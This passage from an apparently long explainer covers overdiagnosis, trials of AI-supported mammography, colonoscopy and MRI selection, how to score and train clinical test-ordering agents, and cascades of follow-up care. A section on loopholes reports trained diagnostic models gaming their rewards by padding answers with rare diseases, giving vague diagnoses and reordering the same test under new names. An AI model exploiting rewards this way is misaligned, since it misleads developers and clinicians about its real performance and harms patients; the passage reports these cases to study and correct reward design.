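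The argument about timing is sound, so one way to test for overdiagnosis is to follow screened and unscreened groups until the unscreened group has had time to catch up. Grannis cites the National Lung Screening Trial, which found only 1% more lung cancers in the CT group, although Welch and others had suggested in 2007 that up to 80% of CT-detected lung cancers might be overdiagnosed. The comparison group had chest X-rays, which might also overdiagnose some cancers, but hardly enough to make the 80% estimate plausible. The fall in deaths is weaker evidence, because treatment also improved and screening can save some people while overdiagnosing others.

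The dispute matters less for a single order than you might expect from how heated it is, because the choice of estimate changes the decision only for patients whose risk falls between the resulting test thresholds. In the worked example, the threshold is 1.05% with no overdiagnosis, about 1.19% if a tenth of detections are overdiagnosed, and 1.74% if a third are. An agent that tests whole populations could still encounter a great many patients in that range.

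### How a proxy fails when an agent optimises it

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. The paper is theoretical, and the ordering examples below are invented.

In the regressional variant, the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose a hospital tries 20 versions of an agent for a month each and keeps the one that finds the most cases. That version probably had somewhat sicker patients than the others. If half the variation in scores is due to chance, we should expect a version that beat the average by 4 cases per 1,000 patients to beat it by only 2 the next month. A longer trial reduces this problem but doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

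The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Among patients at high risk, finding more cases usually means helping more people. To find still more cases, an agent has to move on to people at lower risk. The table shows an agent doing this across four groups of 1,000 patients, using the earlier example in which a third of detections are overdiagnosed.

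| Groups tested so far, by risk | Total detections | Total net points |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28.5 | +725 |
| 3% and 1.5% | 42.75 | +587 |
| 3%, 1.5% and 1% | 52.25 | +162 |
| All four, including 0.2% | 54.15 | −723 |

The detection score rises at every step, while the benefit to patients falls after the first group.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Hospitals that find many early cancers might have fewer cancer deaths because they also have better surgeons. An agent that orders more scans at a hospital with poor surgeons would find more early cancers, but it would not improve the surgery.

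In the adversarial variant, someone with a different aim exploits the measure. A supplier paid for each confirmed case could loosen the definition of "confirmed" or count a cancer and its spread to a lymph node as two cases. A hospital that earns money from scans could set the agent to favour them and justify this by citing the detection score.

A larger penalty for missed cases wouldn't fix any of these faults, and would make the extremal one worse. More data helps with noise, and definitions that the interested party can't change help against an adversary. Addressing the other two faults requires evidence that acting on the proxy helps patients, which is why randomised trials matter so much here.

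### Trials of AI-supported mammography

The best trials of AI detection test AI that advises clinicians, not agents that place orders. The largest completed one, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each one.

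Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the extra findings:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers, which have not invaded nearby tissue | 68 | 45 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |

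With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers and made 83 more recalls, though chance could explain the difference in recalls. The number of false positives was almost the same, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. On the usual measures of accuracy, this is an excellent result for AI.

The type of cancer matters too. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, but overdiagnosed invasive cancers would also tend to be small and confined to the breast, so size and spread can't distinguish the two. The grades of the extra in situ cancers are better evidence in the AI's favour, because about half were high-grade and there was no increase in the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless.

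Earlier warnings relied on interim results, and the full trial supports only a weaker version of the concern. An editorial by Segnan and Ponti, reported in The Hospitalist, urged caution about overdiagnosis. In the interim results, in situ cancers made up 25% of cancers found with AI support and 19% of those found without it, compared with 20% and 17% in the full trial. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* says the interim results showed nearly twice as many in situ cancers with AI, but the full trial found 51% more.

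Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are a better test because they show what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference met the trial's goal of showing that AI was not meaningfully worse, but it did not show that AI was better, because the margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the trial did not formally test these differences.

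Those rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. The other 65 or so would have been found at the next screening, years later, or never. Finding a cancer one screening round earlier may well help, and longer follow-up could separate these possibilities, but an agent that earned a point for each extra cancer would get all 76 points before that follow-up.

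Even sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, can reward overdiagnosis. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. If the readers without AI support had found 65 more harmless cancers and prevented none of their interval cancers, their sensitivity would have risen to about 78% with no benefit to any woman.

Specialists disagree about how much weight to give these gaps. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says that AI is not merely raising more suspicions, because false positives did not increase, but also notes that the trial tested one AI system in one country and did not assess long-term outcomes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

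Other ways of using AI have given different results. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two reading strategies in the same 31,301 Spanish women. In one, AI declared low-risk mammograms normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This increased cancer detection by 15.2% and cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, but recalls also rose by 14.8%, so the strategy failed its test on recalls. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography but held steady with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a South Korean study in which AI support for single readers increased cancer detection by 13.8% with no significant change in recalls. The review also calculates an average effect across three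 trials but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

A much larger English trial may reduce the uncertainty. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### When AI chooses who gets a scan

One trial comes closer to the work of an ordering agent, although its AI chose candidates for a scan and did not place the orders. In ScreenTrustMRI, an AI tool used the normal mammograms of 59,810 Swedish women to give each woman a risk score. According to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, it rated 7.6% of them as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part, and researchers offered about half of them an MRI scan.

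The benefit of MRI was large. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had a late detection, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. A late detection meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu et al., 2024) reports interim results for the 559 women who had the scan. Radiologists flagged 95 of them for more tests, and 71 had a biopsy. Of those 71, 36 had cancer and 35 did not. The other 24 had lesions that doctors could not locate for a biopsy, so under the protocol, they were due for more MRI scans at 6, 12 and 24 months. Better selection can evidently make an expensive test far more productive. The yield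 was 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, nearly four times the 16.5 in an earlier Dutch trial that selected women by breast density alone.

The final comparison probably makes the MRI group's results look somewhat better than they were. About a quarter of the tumours that MRI found measured 17 mm or more. If these had counted as late, the rate would have been higher than 4.8 per 1,000, so they apparently weren't counted. A 20 mm tumour would then count as a failure if the next mammogram found it but not if the extra MRI did. The tool's developers also helped run the trial. Even so, Hall reports 19.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, a measure that doesn't depend on tumour size. Gudmundsson notes that the effect on deaths is unknown and that the tool is not yet approved for clinical use.

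An agent that orders MRIs should not order them for women the AI rated low-risk. Without an MRI, these women had just under 3 late detections per 1,000. In the high-risk group, about 106 of every 1,000 scans raised a flag that had not led to a cancer diagnosis by the interim report. If that rate held for low-risk women, scanning 1,000 of them would raise about 100 such flags and prevent at most 3 late detections.

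### Trials of AI in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible polyps on the screen for the doctor to inspect. In trials, researchers usually judge the AI by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. This rate is already the main quality measure for doctors who do colonoscopies. It counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large, dangerous one.

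AI raises the adenoma detection rate. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, Repici and colleagues found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without. A trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues found them in 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without. In Repici's trial, the gain came from small adenomas. The share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6–9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%.

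Most small adenomas never become cancer, but removing one can prevent a cancer, which a mammogram can't do, so the extra findings could be worth having. Neither trial measured colorectal cancer or deaths from it, so they can't show how many removals prevented a cancer.

*Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 randomised trials. AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 35.9% to 44.0%, but it did not increase the number of advanced adenomas found, the type most likely to turn into cancer. Doctors using AI also removed more growths that were not adenomas, 0.52 per colonoscopy compared with 0.34 without it. Each removal carries a small risk of bleeding, and finding more adenomas can lead to an earlier repeat colonoscopy. An agent that scheduled repeats based on the number of adenomas found would therefore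 book more early repeats.

### Looking for other diseases in existing scans

AI can also search a scan for conditions unrelated to the reason it was taken, which is called opportunistic screening. A chest CT ordered for pneumonia also shows the density of the spine and any calcium in the heart's arteries, which is a sign of heart disease. In November 2026, the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared software that measures lung nodules and artery calcium on chest CTs.

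The extra reading costs almost nothing and adds no radiation, but its false positives still do harm. For this reason, leaving out the cost of the test in the worked example halves the threshold but doesn't bring it to zero. Waite and colleagues report that 20–40% of CT and MRI examinations already show an incidental finding, and that these patients usually have a low chance of meaningful disease, since nobody had a reason to suspect it.

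Searching for more conditions produces more false alarms. If software checks ten independent measures on each scan and each one wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, about 40% of healthy people will get at least one flag. *How precision medicine and screening with big data could increase overdiagnosis* (Vogt, Green and colleagues, 2019) warned of this kind of problem with tools that repeatedly measure many variables. Its argument was largely a forecast, and it is stronger if an agent can order a follow-up test for every flag.

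Opportunistic screening can still prompt useful care. In the NOTIFY-1 trial (Sandhu et al., 2023), an algorithm found artery calcium on old chest CTs. The researchers randomly assigned 173 patients who were not taking statins, which lower the risk of heart attack, to notification or usual care. Within six months, 51.2% of the notified patients had a statin prescription, compared with 6.9% of the others. This target is better than most because the finding led to a treatment with well-established benefits. The trial was too small to show whether notification prevented heart attacks.

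A sensible rule is to let an agent search existing scans only for conditions on an agreed list, each with a treatment that helps people whose disease was found this way. Artery calcium would be a good candidate for the list, but small thyroid nodules would not.

### Comparing candidate scores

Scoring the agent on how often it agrees with past orders is the easiest alternative to counting cases, because the data already exist. But an agent that matched past orders perfectly would reproduce both the overuse and the underuse that Zhi and colleagues found in laboratory testing.

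The final diagnosis can be wrong or irrelevant, even though it looks like a more objective basis for scoring the agent. The Lown Institute notes that pathologists often disagree about whether a small abnormality is cancer at all. It also quotes Adamson and Welch's warning that algorithms may be no better than people at telling which tumours will cause symptoms or death. Adamson and Welch suggest training AI to identify the cases on which pathologists disagree. That would at least let developers score the agent differently on doubtful cancers than on clear ones.

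Pointless tests earn less credit if the agent is scored on change of management, meaning whether a result altered the patient's care. Waite and colleagues cite a study of trauma patients in which doctors ordered 38% of CT scans for defensive reasons, and only 2.2% of the patients who had such scans were treated differently as a result. A detection score could have rewarded any incidental finding on those scans, while a management score would have given most of the scans no credit. But a management score also rewards harmful changes, which is a serious flaw. Nearly every thyroid cancer in South Korea led to treatment, so the agent would have scored almost full marks. The score also undervalues a negative result that rightly confirms a plan to send someone home, unless it counts the treatment the patient would otherwise have had.

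Patient outcomes are the measure closest to the goal. At an event described by the Lown Institute, the researcher Ziad Obermeyer argued for training algorithms on what happens to patients rather than on human judgement. But measuring outcomes takes many patients and a long time. The MASAI trial followed more than 100,000 women for two years and still couldn't establish whether AI reduced interval cancers. A single hospital could not measure an agent's effect on cancer deaths before a new version replaced the agent.

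No single score is good enough, but the best compromise is probably to score the agent each week on beneficial changes in management, with deductions for false positives, probable overdiagnosis and the cost of each test. A panel independent of the developer should decide which changes count as beneficial, using trials that measured outcomes. The hospital should then compare outcomes between similar patients treated with and without the agent, preferably assigned at random, and revise the score if it doesn't match those outcomes. The number of detections is still worth recording, because a fall could reveal underuse, but detections alone shouldn't raise the agent's score.

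| Score | How it can be inflated | How long it takes to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | Testing people at low risk, finding harmless disease, loosening the definition of a case | Days to weeks |
| Agreement with past orders | Copying routine and defensive orders, including panels nobody needed | Almost no time if records exist |
| Final diagnosis | Ordering tests until some diagnosis is confirmed, or counting harmless disease as a success | Days to months, or up to two years when doctors can only watch a lesion |
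| Change of management | Treating borderline findings, or counting further tests and referrals as changes | Weeks to months |
| Patient outcome | Choosing healthier patients, or reporting survival after diagnosis instead of deaths in the whole group | Weeks for pain, about two years for interval cancers, often ten or more for cancer deaths |

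## Training the agent to ask for enough and then stop

A score changes what an agent orders only if the agent is trained on it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many cases, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For an ordering agent, each attempt is a series of orders followed by a decision, such as a diagnosis or treatment. The agent has to learn which tests to order, when to stop and what to do next. All the evidence in this section comes from AI models working on invented or recorded cases rather than treating patients.

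### Why a score at the end can't show which test helped

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimisation. The agent attempts the same case several times, and each attempt gets a score. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and the choices in below-average attempts less likely. If the score depends only on the result, every choice in an attempt gets the same adjustment.

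Suppose an agent sees a patient with chest pain, orders an ECG, a troponin test and a vitamin D test, and correctly diagnoses a heart attack. The vitamin D test contributed nothing, but training reinforces it as much as the other two. Over thousands of attempts, such errors tend to cancel out, because the agent orders vitamin D tests in bad attempts as well as good ones. But there may be too few attempts involving a rare emergency for the errors to cancel out.

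Penalizing an agent for each order discourages useless tests, but it also means that an agent that orders one test and guesses right scores higher than one that orders four and reaches the same answer on good evidence. If most patients have nothing serious, guessing will usually score higher.

### A reward with a price for each order

A reward for an ordering agent needs at least three terms:

reward = value of the outcome − price × number of orders − penalty × number of harms

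In this invented example, a correct decision is worth 100 points. The agent decides correctly for 50% of patients without any tests, and for 70%, 82%, 88%, 91% and 91.5% after one, two, three, four and five tests. Each test causes a real loss of 3 points in money and inconvenience. It also has a one in ten chance of causing a false alarm that does 10 points of harm, so the total loss averages 4 points per test. An agent that maximises its reward keeps ordering tests until the next one would add less than the price plus the expected penalty.

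| Price per order | Penalty per false alarm | Tests ordered | Correct decisions | Real net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 91.5% | 71.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 91% | 75 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 88% | 76 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 82% | 74 |
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 70% | 66 |
| 25 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 50 |

The agent should order three tests, because the third adds 6 points, more than the 4 subtracted for ordering it, and the fourth adds only 3. The agent orders too many tests when training deducts nothing for each one, and too few when it deducts 8 points or more. With the penalty in place, any deduction between 2 and 5 points per test leads the agent to order three, so the deduction doesn't have to be exact.

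Here, a penalty for testing that is far too high does more damage than no penalty, because the first tests are so useful. With healthier patients, having no penalty does more damage. If the agent would decide correctly for 98% of patients without testing, five tests could add at most 2 points and would subtract 20.

Some research systems already include prices. The objective in *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) subtracts a price for each test, based on its cost relative to the most expensive test. A single weight sets how much these prices count against accuracy. *EvoClinician* (2026) describes a benchmark that charges for each test and each turn of the conversation, using a price table that users can replace. A hospital could enter its own costs in such a table.

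### When the price is right but the agent asks too little

Even with the correct penalty for each order, an agent may order too much or too little, because training may not find the best policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) measured the gap between the trained policy and the best one in three simulated tasks. In the refill task, the agent decides whether to approve, change, deny or escalate a prescription renewal. In the diagnostics task, it assesses chest or abdominal pain and chooses a response, up to emergency treatment. In the dosing task, it weighs the risks of clots and bleeding and chooses no blood thinner, a reduced dose or a full dose.

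The agent starts with little information and can ask for findings, including test results, one at a time. Each question lowers the reward by 0.03, so an action worth 0.90 earns 0.81 after three questions. The reward has no separate penalty for harm because the value of each action already depends on how ill the patient is. Since Murphy and Saenz wrote the rules of the simulation, they could calculate the best policy exactly. Under that policy, the agent asks a question only when the value of information exceeds the 0.03 deduction.

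The agent was MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model. It practised on 300 cases per task, and the main tests used 60 new ones. Murphy and Saenz compared three kinds of training:

- Outcome-only training used the reward just described.
- Information-credit training added points for reducing uncertainty about the patient's condition. These points went into the total for the whole attempt, so training still adjusted all the questions together, but an informed answer could now outscore a lucky one.
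- Decoupled training alternated between a phase in which the agent could only gather evidence and a phase in which it could only choose an action.

Murphy and Saenz then scored every agent on the original reward, without the extra points. These are the results for diagnostics, where the best policy asks about 3.9 questions per case:

| Training | Questions per case | Average reward | Average reward in high-risk cases |
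|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
| Outcome only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| Information credit | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.157 |
| Decoupled, best checkpoint | 4.4 | 0.329 | 0.248 |
| Decoupled, end of training | 5.0 | 0.304 | 0.158 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward but made the agent worse at high-risk cases. For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best policy is to ask for four findings and then start emergency treatment, which earns a reward of 0.83. In 6 of 12 attempts, the outcome-only agent asked one question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17. Such losses barely affect the average when emergencies are rare.

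Information credit helped most with the 35 moderate-risk cases. With outcome-only training, at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward in 38% of these cases. Information credit raised this to 67%, although the agent still asked only about half as many questions as the best policy. Decoupled training made the agent keep asking on low-risk cases when it should have stopped, which lowered the share of those cases meeting this threshold from 48% to 4%.

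The high-risk figures come from only two patients, so they illustrate a failure but don't measure how common it is. The decoupled results come from a single training run, and Murphy and Saenz picked its best checkpoint using the test cases, which inflates the results. They also chose the value of each action. A larger model might learn better. The finding that outcome-only training led the agent to ask too few questions is better supported, because it held in three separate runs.

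Giving the agent good examples first did not prevent the problem. In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz had the model imitate 800 sound consultations. It then asked 2.8 questions per case and averaged 0.195 in high-risk cases. Outcome-only training cut the questions to 1.3 per case and the high-risk average to 0.032. But the overall average rose from 0.318 to 0.431, so a developer who looked only at that number would have seen an improvement.

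Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for missing examples. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk example from the diagnostics training set, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so later training had no such choices to reinforce. When they kept 30% of these examples, the agent handled high-risk cases well, but only in some attempts. Further training made its typical high-risk attempt less bad, but the share of high-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best policy fell from 100% to 14% with information credit and to 36% with decoupled training. Developers should therefore check that the training examples cover emergencies before relying on reinforcement learning to improve how the agent handles them.

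### How much to pay for information

In the dosing task, Murphy and Saenz varied the weight on information credit. A useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units, so its credit was about a third of the weight.

| Weight on information | Credit for a useful question | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 |

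The best policy asks an average of about 2.8 questions. When the credit for an informative question has a weight of 0.1, it roughly cancels the 0.03 penalty for asking. At a weight of 0.2, the credit is more than twice the penalty, so the agent gains reward from each informative question even if the answer can't change the dose.

Asking the right number of questions did not improve the dosing decisions enough to offset the penalty for asking them. The average reward was −0.036 at a weight of 0.1, compared with −0.012 for outcome-only training. Murphy and Saenz point out that there is little to gain on this task, because giving everyone the same treatment does nearly as well as the best policy. Each row also comes from a single run. Still, the results suggest that developers can't simply copy a weight from one task to another.

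Reducing uncertainty can also be the wrong aim. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe a patient whose estimated risk is very low. A useful test might raise the estimate to a middling level, which increases uncertainty, so a worthless test that leaves the estimate near zero would score better by that measure. Their system, ACTMED, therefore chooses the test expected to shift the probability most, in either direction.

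ACTMED uses no reinforcement learning. In experiments on kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, it could order up to three tests per patient. It averaged about 2.1 tests with the loosest stopping rule and 1.6 with the strictest, and was at least as accurate as methods that always used three. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of its decisions reasonable. The experiments covered only about 1,000 patients. They also gave every test the same cost, so they didn't test whether ACTMED would choose a cheap blood test over an expensive scan.

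### Rewarding tests by what follows them

Another option is to reward each test according to what the agent does with the result. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built practice cases from 2,896 published case reports. Its agent has 27 billion parameters, orders at most one test per turn for up to eight turns, and names its leading diagnosis each time. A correct final diagnosis earns 1 point, and tests can earn at most 0.4, so that ordering them cannot outweigh a correct diagnosis.

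The researchers compared three versions. The first gave no reward for tests. The second rewarded overlap between the tests the agent ordered and those in the case report. The third, the "gated" version, did the same but gave no credit for a test if the agent's leading diagnosis then moved further from the correct one on a map of related diseases.

| Reward for tests | Accuracy on standard cases | Accuracy on rare diseases | Tests followed by a move away from the right answer |
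|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% | Not reported |
| Overlap | 75% | 73% | 15.2% |
| Gated overlap | 77% | 73% | 4.6% |

The gated reward made harmful changes of diagnosis much rarer, but it did not make tests more likely to improve the diagnosis. About 35% of tests were followed by a move towards the right answer with either kind of overlap, so the share followed by no movement rose from about 50% to 60%. Because a test still earns credit when the diagnosis stays the same, the agent may partly have learned to keep its first diagnosis. Some of the tests followed by no movement will have confirmed a correct diagnosis, and others were probably unnecessary.

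Hsu and colleagues also estimated the cost of the tests in 100 rare-disease cases, using US Medicare fees:

| Model | Cost per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | $840.58 | 46% |
| Trained agent | $1,010.63 | 70% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | $1,162.40 | 62% |

Training raised spending by 20%, or about $700 for each additional correct diagnosis. Every patient in these cases had a disease that somebody thought worth publishing, so this apparent good value may not extend to healthy people for whom the right decision is to order nothing. The agent's reward also included no explicit penalty for each order.

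Choosing training examples carefully can also reduce unnecessary tests. In the same project, Hsu and colleagues trained a smaller model only to imitate consultations, after removing turns in which the diagnosis changed for reasons unrelated to the tests. A clinician who didn't know which model was which judged 18.4% of the smaller model's tests redundant, compared with 49.1% for the model it was built on.

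### When the reward pays for more evidence

*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that of agents reaching correct diagnoses without enough evidence. Its reward for a correct diagnosis depends on the share of available imaging reports the agent has obtained. The agent gets 10% of the credit with none of the reports, 55% with a quarter of them, and 100% with all of them. This diagnosis reward includes no penalty per order, although the agent has a limited number of turns.

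A version of the agent that had only imitated examples spent 10.2 turns per case on investigation and ordered 66.4% of the available tests. The trained agent spent 17.8 turns and ordered 83.9% of the tests, and accuracy rose from 24.7% to 37.1%. Some of the extra orders were probably justified, since these were rare diseases, but the reward gave the agent no reason to leave out the others. OpenAI's GPT-5 spent 12.8 turns on investigation and was right in 54.2% of cases, so a more capable model can do better with less investigation.

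### Loopholes in diagnostic training

Goodhart's law also applies during training, and agents have exploited several diagnostic rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that their model added rare diseases to its answer in every case, because one of them was occasionally right. It also gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The researchers responded by penalising answers that contradicted basic facts, such as a diagnosis impossible for the patient's sex. They also compared each diagnosis with a list of similar but wrong ones, and penalised it as too vague if it matched most of them.

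A long list of possible diagnoses can also lead to overuse. Hua and colleagues observe that language models tend to request redundant examinations to check every disease on a broad list. A reward that gives full marks for including the right diagnosis anywhere on the list encourages this. They instead give a higher reward for a short list with the right diagnosis near the top. At the setting they used once test results were available, the right diagnosis earns 1 point if it is the only one listed, 0.56 if it is first of three, and 0.15 if it is third of three. The average initial list fell from 9.56 diagnoses to 7.39, and the accuracy of the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%.

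Hsu and colleagues found that the agent exploited loopholes in the rewards for the tests themselves. When they gave partial credit for tests that resembled those in the case report, the agent ordered tests with similar names that served a different diagnostic purpose. It also reordered the same test under new names, so they added a penalty for repetition. Without a term that encouraged varied choices, the agent tended to order the same common panels for every patient. This would be easy to miss in a hospital, where clinicians order routine panels all the time.

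### Limits on serious harm

Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward lets the agent accept harm whenever the gain in accuracy is large enough. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that this is dangerous in medicine, and that training should maximise accuracy within fixed limits on safety failures and test costs. It counts both missed and unnecessary referrals as safety failures. Training with these limits worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the paper's simulated general practice, but safety failures remained too common for clinical use.

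*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a veto instead. Software scores each of the agent's turns on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning and empathy. If the safety score is too low, the turn earns −1 whatever the other scores are.

Accepting some harm for a larger benefit can be reasonable, and doctors do it with every biopsy. If a developer had valued every harm correctly, a simple penalty for each would be enough. Fixed limits are useful because those values are often wrong, and they make most sense for a few grave harms, with simple penalties for the rest. The grave harms should include some caused by testing, such as a serious complication of an unnecessary biopsy. If the limits covered only missed diseases, they would push the agent towards overuse.

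### Predicting the direction of error

Reinforcement learning has no built-in tendency towards overuse or underuse. Murphy and Saenz produced both with the same model, cases and penalty per question by changing only how they rewarded the agent during training. An agent rewarded for detections or for gathering evidence, with no penalty per order, will probably order too much. A penalty can lead to underuse even when it is set correctly, and the missed tests may matter most for the few patients who are seriously ill.

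Anyone buying an ordering agent should therefore ask the developer for the full training reward, including the penalty for each order and the harms it covers. They should also ask how many tests the agent ordered before and after training, separately for low-risk and high-risk patients. If the overall average fell from 2.5 tests to 1.8, low-risk patients could be avoiding unnecessary tests while high-risk patients miss ones they badly need, and the average alone wouldn't show this.

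## Counting what one order leads to

A price per order is too low if it leaves out the cascade the order may set off. The cascade measurements below all come from orders placed by people, and the evidence on teams of AI agents comes from simulated tasks.

### How a routine ECG can end in a procedure

Suppose a clinic does a routine ECG on a patient before cataract surgery, a low-risk eye operation. The ECG shows a slightly slow heartbeat, so the doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist, who orders a heart scan. One area on the scan looks doubtful, so the patient has a cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube through a blood vessel to the heart. This test shows that the arteries are clear.

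Each step in the cascade looks reasonable because the probability of disease rises along the way. The table covers 1,000 patients, 1% of whom have heart disease, and assumes the ECG is as accurate as the blood test in the earlier worked example. The cardiologist sends half of the healthy patients for a scan, and a quarter of their scans look abnormal. For simplicity, no step after the ECG misses a patient with heart disease.

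| Step | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Chance of disease before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Cardiologist | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| Scan | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Catheterisation | 9.5 | 12.4 | 43% |

A doctor who sees a 43% chance of heart disease has good reason to investigate. The weak decision was ordering the ECG, which seemed inexpensive and harmless at the time.

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) analysed answers from 376 US internists. Of those who had followed up their most recent incidental finding, 59% said they did so because it seemed clinically important, 44% because it was the local norm and 31% because they worried about being sued. A third of the internists said the test that started the cascade may not have been appropriate.

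### Follow-on care after cheap tests

*Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) measured what happens after ECGs like the one above. It used Medicare claims for 110,183 people aged 66 or over who had cataract surgery and no known heart disease. Routine testing before this operation doesn't improve outcomes, yet 12,408 of these people had an ECG. Within 90 days, 15.9% of those who had an ECG had at least one event that could have followed from it, such as a heart test or a visit to a cardiologist. A quarter of the patients with such an event had four or more.

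Most of these events would probably have happened anyway. The ECG group had 50 events per 100 people, while people who had no heart test before surgery had 37 per 100. After adjusting for differences such as age and other illnesses, the ECG group had 10.9 extra events per 100 people. The estimate falls to 5.1 if the heart tests done between the ECG and the operation were also routine preparation. By the higher estimate, 100 ECGs led to 2.9 extra heart ultrasounds, 2.0 extra stress tests and 1.4 extra first visits to a cardiologist. There was about one extra catheterisation for every 670 ECGs.

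The extra care cost up to $565 per person who had an ECG, about ten times the price of the ECG. Across Medicare, that came to roughly $35 million a year, on top of $3.3 million for the ECGs. If all the extra spending went to the 15.9% with a possible cascade, it would average about $3,550 per patient. The cost of a cascade that the ECG caused could be higher, because some of these patients would have seen a cardiologist anyway.

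The cost figures are less reliable than the event counts. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per person in the ECG group, about three times the $565 that the cascade events explain. Either the cascades spread into other kinds of care, or the ECG group was sicker in ways the claims didn't show, in which case some of the $565 has nothing to do with the ECG.

In *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020) followed a healthier group of 75,275 Medicare patients who had an annual wellness visit and no recorded reason for any of three common tests. About 19% had at least one of the tests anyway.

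| Test | Share of patients tested | Extra events per 100 people tested | Extra spending per person, excluding hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 7.2% | 6.1 | $9.62 |
| Urine test | 10.0% | 5.4 | $7.46 |
| Thyroid test | 8.7% | −1.0 | $0.02 |

In the wellness study, the number of extra events after an ECG was within the range from the cataract study, but the extra spending was almost 60 times lower. The wellness study excluded hospital stays and limited the influence of the largest bills, so a few very expensive patients may account for much of the cataract study's $565. A developer setting a price for an ECG should rely more on the event rates than on either dollar figure.

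The number for thyroid tests may be negative because a normal result spares a few people later tests, or because the tested patients differed slightly from the others. If they differed, the estimates for ECGs and urine tests could also be wrong by about one event per 100 people.

*Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* found that each $1 spent on low-value PSA tests for men of 70 or over came with another $6 of follow-on care. The $6 covers only procedures, not office visits or surgeons' fees.

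### Cascades after breast MRI

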